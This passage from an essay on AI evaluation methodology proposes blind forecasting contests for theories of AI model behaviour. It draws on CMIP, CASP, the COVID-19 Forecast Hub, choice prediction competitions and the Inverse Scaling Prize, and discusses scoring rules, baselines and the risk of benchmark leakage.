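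A shared protocol can also narrow a field, as Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue CMIP has done to climate science. Every major laboratory wants its most complex climate model ready for the next phase, which takes effort away from simpler models that may explain more. They accept that CMIP has made research more efficient, but question whether it has made scientists better at understanding the climate. In AI, an intercomparison scored on benchmark results would favour fitted curves over accounts of mechanism, because fitting curves is the easiest way to produce the required numbers. CMIP6 offers a partial remedy. It kept a small core of compulsory experiments and made the rest voluntary, so groups with different interests could pursue their own questions under the same rules.

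### A public record of model behaviour

The closest proposal for AI comes from Transluce, a research organisation that in 2026 called for public infrastructure to measure how models behave. The proposal focuses on behaviour with no simple right answer, such as how a chatbot treats a distressed user. Transluce wants simulated situations that resemble real use, automated judges that apply a written rubric much as people would, and methods consistent enough to compare companies' models and follow them over time. The data would be open, and outsiders could challenge an evaluation, search old transcripts for behaviour its designers had missed, or apply one group's rubric to another group's simulations.

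Measuring many models in the same way is worthwhile in itself. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), for instance, found that a behaviour reported in one model varied across a larger set of models. The proposal would also help separate changes in models from changes in measurement, because Transluce wants researchers to be able to rerun an evaluation while changing one thing at a time.

Like CMIP, the proposal has shared methods, an open archive and analysis by outsiders, but it would compare AI models rather than theories about them. It would improve observations, as better weather stations would in climate science. Nobody would have to submit a prediction, so supporters of two rival explanations could both look at the new results and claim to have expected them. The proposal also lacks common inputs for theories to work from, data withheld for testing and a rule for deciding which theory did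 better.

Its openness would make a fair test harder if every transcript became public immediately, because theorists could fit their theories to the results and developers could train on the questions. An intercomparison could use the same infrastructure but release results only after the organisers had collected predictions from every theory and from a simple baseline such as "the same as the previous release". As with preregistration, the theorists would have to commit to their predictions before the model's release date, or the developer would have to give the organisers early access.

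## Blind prediction contests: proteins, epidemics and human choice

In a blind prediction contest, entrants must submit their answers before they can see the data, whereas climate scientists mostly score their simulations on weather already on record. Researchers have run blind contests on the shapes of proteins, the course of an epidemic and how people choose between gambles. Each contest hides the data differently and shows something about what a contest for theories of AI behaviour could achieve.

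### Proteins: structures that nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested methods for computing that shape from the amino acid sequence. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, laboratories that have worked out a structure by experiment share it with the organisers before publishing. The organisers release the sequence, research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors score them blind.

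For the 2024 round, 56 laboratories in 15 countries offered 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 research groups sent in more than 128,000 predictions. The main score for single proteins measures how closely the predicted backbone matches the experimental one, with a maximum of 100. In 2020, when Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold2, the median of the best predictions rose above 90. It has hardly risen since, probably because the experiments are not precise enough to reveal further improvement. The 2020 result was hard to dispute because nobody could have fitted a method to structures that were still unpublished.

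The margin of victory is now small. The best group on single proteins in 2024, Yang-Server, had about the same median score as the public AlphaFold3 server and a higher average, because it made fewer bad predictions. Most of the successful methods used some version of AlphaFold. AlphaFold3, run only as a control, clearly beat every participating group at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. Without that control, the winning group's method would have looked like a bigger advance than it was.

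The success did not extend to RNA, a different kind of molecule. On the contest's 42 RNA targets, deep learning did no better than older methods, and almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training.

CASP has no official combined forecast. Picking the best prediction for each protein would beat any single group, but it requires knowing the answer. Groups that submit several structures for one target also can't be sure which is best. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the leading groups' advantage shrank when only each group's first submitted structure counted. A contest between theories should score one forecast per team, chosen in advance, because a team that submits several may get one right by luck.

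### Epidemics: next month's deaths

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Each week, teams forecast the number of deaths that each state would report in each of the next four weeks. Nobody had to hide the data from the teams, because the data did not exist yet. Teams could use any method, and by May 2022 they had submitted over 92 million predictions from 110 forecasting methods, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

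Teams had to state their uncertainty by giving 23 quantiles for each forecast. A quantile is a number that the result will fall below with a stated probability. The 25% and 75% quantiles, for example, enclose an interval that should contain the result half of the time. If an interval runs from l to u and should miss the result with probability α, its score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

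Lower scores are better. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the 50% interval is 40 to 60 deaths and the result is 30. The interval is 20 wide and misses by 10. The miss is multiplied by 2/α, which is 4 here, so the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. The table adds three invented forecasts of the same result.

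| 50% interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 to 52 | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 25 to 75 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 to 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The rule penalises both false precision and forecasts too vague to fail. It is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of fewer than 40 deaths. Lowering the bottom of the interval from 40 to 39 adds a one-point penalty for the extra width. It saves four points if the result is lower still, which happens about a quarter of the time, so the expected saving is also one point and the forecaster gains nothing by moving the boundary. The Hub's main measure, the weighted interval score, combines the scores of 11 such intervals with the error of the median.

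Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 entries over 79 weeks. One was a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week, with a range based on past weekly changes. Another combined the submitted forecasts, for most of the period by taking their median at each quantile. In the table, a relative score of 1 means an entry did as well as the baseline.

| Entry | Relative score | Results inside the 95% interval |
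|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes, best single entry | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm, second-best single entry | 0.64 | 86% |
| Same as last week | 1.00 | 88% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1, lowest-ranked entry | 3.17 | 87% |

The combined forecast was only slightly better than the best single entry, but nobody knew in advance which entry that would be. The combined forecast ranked first for individual results less often than any other entry, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only entry to beat the baseline in every location, and nine of the others failed to beat the baseline overall.

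A reliable median forecast is what matters for public health, but it is less useful for testing theories, because combining forecasts from rival explanations does not produce an explanation. Some of the most accurate single entries simulated how the disease spreads and others mostly extended trends, so the contest did not settle which approach was right.

### When the epidemic changed

Reported cases rise before deaths do, which gave forecasters of deaths an advantage. Forecasters of cases had no such warning and did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that only 7 of 22 entries beat the baseline for individual states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. The combined forecast beat the baseline at both levels, but its intervals were too narrow whenever cases changed quickly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% intervals for the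 following week contained fewer than half of the states' results.

The worst failure came with the Omicron variant. The CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021, and in most places the actual case counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead. Most teams predicted too few cases while an outbreak was growing and too many while it was shrinking. The baseline, which always predicted no change, did better than many of them in these phases because its intervals were wider.

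A new variant is a good comparison for a new AI release, since both change the process that produced the old data. An average over many minor releases could hide a theory's failure on a major one, so a contest should also report results for major releases separately. Organisers would have to decide beforehand which releases count as major. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the moments of change, chosen afterwards, can reward forecasters who always predict dramatic change.

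The comparison also suggests that an AI forecast is more likely to succeed if it uses an early measurement taken after the change has begun. Ruan and colleagues' method does this when it predicts a new model's score on one task from its scores on others, and so does predicting deaths from reported cases. Forecasting a model's behaviour before anyone has tested it is more like forecasting the cases themselves.

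### Human choice: theories against new experiments

The choice prediction competitions come closest to testing theories of behaviour. Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues organised them to compare accounts of how people choose between gambles, such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (Noti, Levi and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 challenge as finding a single account that reproduces 14 well-known biases and also predicts people's decisions.

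*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the 2018 competition. The organisers published people's choices in 210 problems and ran an experiment on 60 more, keeping those results secret until after the deadline. Entrants had to predict how often people would choose each option. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted an entry.

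The organisers also published their own theory, BEAST, for entrants to beat or build on. It assumes that people respond mainly to the average payoff of each option and to how likely they are to regret choosing it. The organisers expressed a theory's accuracy as an "equivalent number of observations". A value of 10 means that the average choice of about ten people predicts the next person's choice as well as the theory does.

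| Entry | Rank | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning that used BEAST's predictions and assumptions | 1 | 23.7 |
| Theory based on BEAST, without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only entry that used no theory of decision-making | 16 | 15.2 |

So theory was valuable on this task, where data were limited. But 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner, so 60 problems were enough to separate good entries from bad ones but not to rank the good ones. The entries were also not independent, because all seven that mixed theory with machine learning used BEAST or a close variant. Publishing a strong baseline probably raised the standard, but it also drew entrants towards the same idea.

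After the contest, Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on 48 of the problems, using only choices people made before learning any outcomes. BEAST scored 15.2, and the best version of prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from rational choice, scored 7.2. This is weaker evidence than the contest, because the researchers already had the results and three of them had helped develop BEAST. They also gave each theory's predictions to a machine-learning program, along with a description of the problem. The program did better than each of the five theories they tried, but it raised BEAST's score only from 15.2 to 16.8.

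### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In the nearest precedent in AI, the Inverse Scaling Prize, entrants rather than organisers supplied the test questions, claiming that larger models would do worse on them. Entrants could measure the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The organisers then ran the questions on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because anyone can make larger models look worse by marking right answers as wrong.

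The contest drew 99 submissions in two rounds, and eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded neither the $100,000 grand prize nor any of the $20,000 second prizes, largely because no entry showed convincingly that the failure it found would matter in practice. In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model has to end the sentence "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models more often chose the familiar "fonder".

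For most winning tasks, the trend held on most of the withheld models, but it did not always hold on larger ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues later obtained results for GPT-4 on some of the tasks.

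| Task | PaLM, as size increases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | falls, then recovers slightly | worse than chance |
| Judging a logical argument | falls, then partly recovers | almost perfect |
| Choosing useful new information | falls | good |
| Judging a bet by its odds, not its outcome | falls, then recovers strongly | good |
| Algebra after misleading examples | rises | almost perfect |

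On several tasks where performance recovered, the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest. The logic task was also a poor test, because the right answer to all 1,236 questions was "yes". The all-prime test of GPT-4 had the same flaw.

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one by mistake, and large models do the right one. That would explain why performance falls and then recovers as models get larger, but they call this explanation speculative and did not test it. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on all four tasks where PaLM had still been getting worse. A trend with size can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the models.

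Researchers keep finding cases of inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents new tasks on which models become less accurate as they use more computation while answering. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 7.7% of benchmark problems and attributes it to prompting, not to a lack of ability. *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026) lists 13 kinds of visual question on which larger models did worse in at least three of four model families. Another 29 kinds showed the pattern in exactly two families, so many of these trends may not carry over to a new developer's models.

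The scoring rule can even determine whether more capable models appear better or worse at forecasting. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) had language models make forecasts and scored the same outputs with two proper scoring rules. More capable models did better under the rule that scores yes-or-no predictions and worse under the one that scores the whole range of values a forecaster considers possible. The paper attributes the second result to overcommitment. Contest organisers must therefore choose the rule before they see any results.

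### A contest for theories of AI behaviour

The Inverse Scaling Prize tested claims on withheld models but did not compare rival theories' predictions of the same result. A contest that did could take most of its rules from the protein, epidemic and human-choice contests.

Independent organisers would write a large set of questions and keep some sealed. They would publish several older models' answers to the rest, as the choice competition did with its 210 problems. Entrants would then give quantile forecasts of the next release's behaviour on the sealed questions, such as how often it gives in to an insistent user or succeeds twice in a row on tasks of a given length. The organisers would choose quantities on which existing theories disagree.

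The developer would give the organisers access to the model before its release. The organisers would run the sealed questions on a fixed snapshot and pass the answers to outside assessors. The assessors would publish scores for every entry, for the median forecast and for a baseline that predicts no change from the previous release. The baseline's range would come from past changes between releases.

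Suppose the last release gave in to users in 30% of conversations, and the baseline's 50% interval for the next one is 26% to 34%. A specific theory predicts further improvement, with an interval of 18% to 26%, and a vague one gives 5% to 55%. If the new model gives in 22% of the time, the baseline scores 8 + 4 × 4 = 24, the specific theory scores 8 and the vague one scores 50. Both theories' intervals contain the result, but only the specific theory beats the baseline, which assumes no change.

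Some projects in 2026 already did part of this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in real use. The researchers registered their first predictions on 6 March, before the release. After the release, they improved their simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, and they report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected an error in the analysis, which made the method they were comparing against look stronger. They had seen the outcomes by then, so the final analysis was no longer blind. In a contest, outsiders would hold the outcomes and score the predictions, so readers would not have to take the team's word for the order of events.

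*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 forecasts for releases expected over the following months, each with a result that would refute it. One is that Claude Opus 4.8 will score between 9 and 10 on a measure of safety, and a score below 9 would refute it. The researchers promised to report every outcome. However, they recorded the forecasts internally rather than with a registration service, and did so on 25 May, at about the time Opus 4.8 came out. Thomas and colleagues used a public registry for their test on later models. In all three projects, the team that made the predictions also scored them, so none compared rival theories on equal terms.

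### Consent, leaks and cost

A developer would have to trust the organisers with an unreleased model and accept results that might embarrass it. Companies agreed to something similar for the Inverse Scaling Prize, although the private models used there were research systems, not products about to go on sale. Laboratories that take part in CASP get something in return, because predicted structures sometimes help them correct errors in their own structures. A developer might similarly value an early warning about its model's behaviour. Without a developer's consent, organisers could still collect forecasts before the release and run the questions on the first day the model is public. They would be testing whatever the company chose to serve, and would have to record its exact version.

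Leaks are a greater danger than in CASP, because a developer that saw the sealed questions could train on them. Running the questions on the developer's servers reveals them to the developer, so each round would need new questions. The forecasts should stay sealed as well. Cramer and colleagues note that an epidemic forecast can alter the behaviour it predicts, and a developer that read a forecast of rising sycophancy might retrain the model before release. That could be good for users, but it would spoil the test. People who work for the developer, or have tried an early version of the model, should compete separately.

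Asking the questions can be cheap. Parikh's tests cost three cents per model, although long tasks for agents cost far more. The time people spend is a bigger burden. In a survey after the 2018 choice competition, 29 respondents reported spending an average of 66 hours on their entries. Assessors also do a great deal of work, and a contest for AI would need them several times a year.

Each round would also provide limited evidence, because it might include only one new model, whereas the Forecast Hub scored entries across 50 states for a year and a half. Asking that model a thousand questions would measure its behaviour precisely but would not show whether a theory works for other models. Organisers would need several rounds, with models from more than one developer, to tell whether a theory had succeeded by luck.

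Even then, the winning forecast might explain nothing. The best forecaster of COVID-19 cases, an entry called LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning programs with weights that its team adjusted by hand each week. The evaluators could not tell which part made it accurate. The entry also stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its method was never tested on the two largest changes that followed.

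A contest could test a theory's assumptions as well as its accuracy. Each team could submit a second forecast with its theory's main assumption removed, such as a version of a failure-rate theory in which the risk no longer changes during a task. If both versions did equally well, the assumption would have added nothing to the forecast's accuracy. Organisers could also include two copies of an open model, one with an extra stage of training, and ask entrants to predict the difference. A theory that attributes a behaviour to that stage has to predict a change, while a curve fitted to past releases would be of little help in predicting one.
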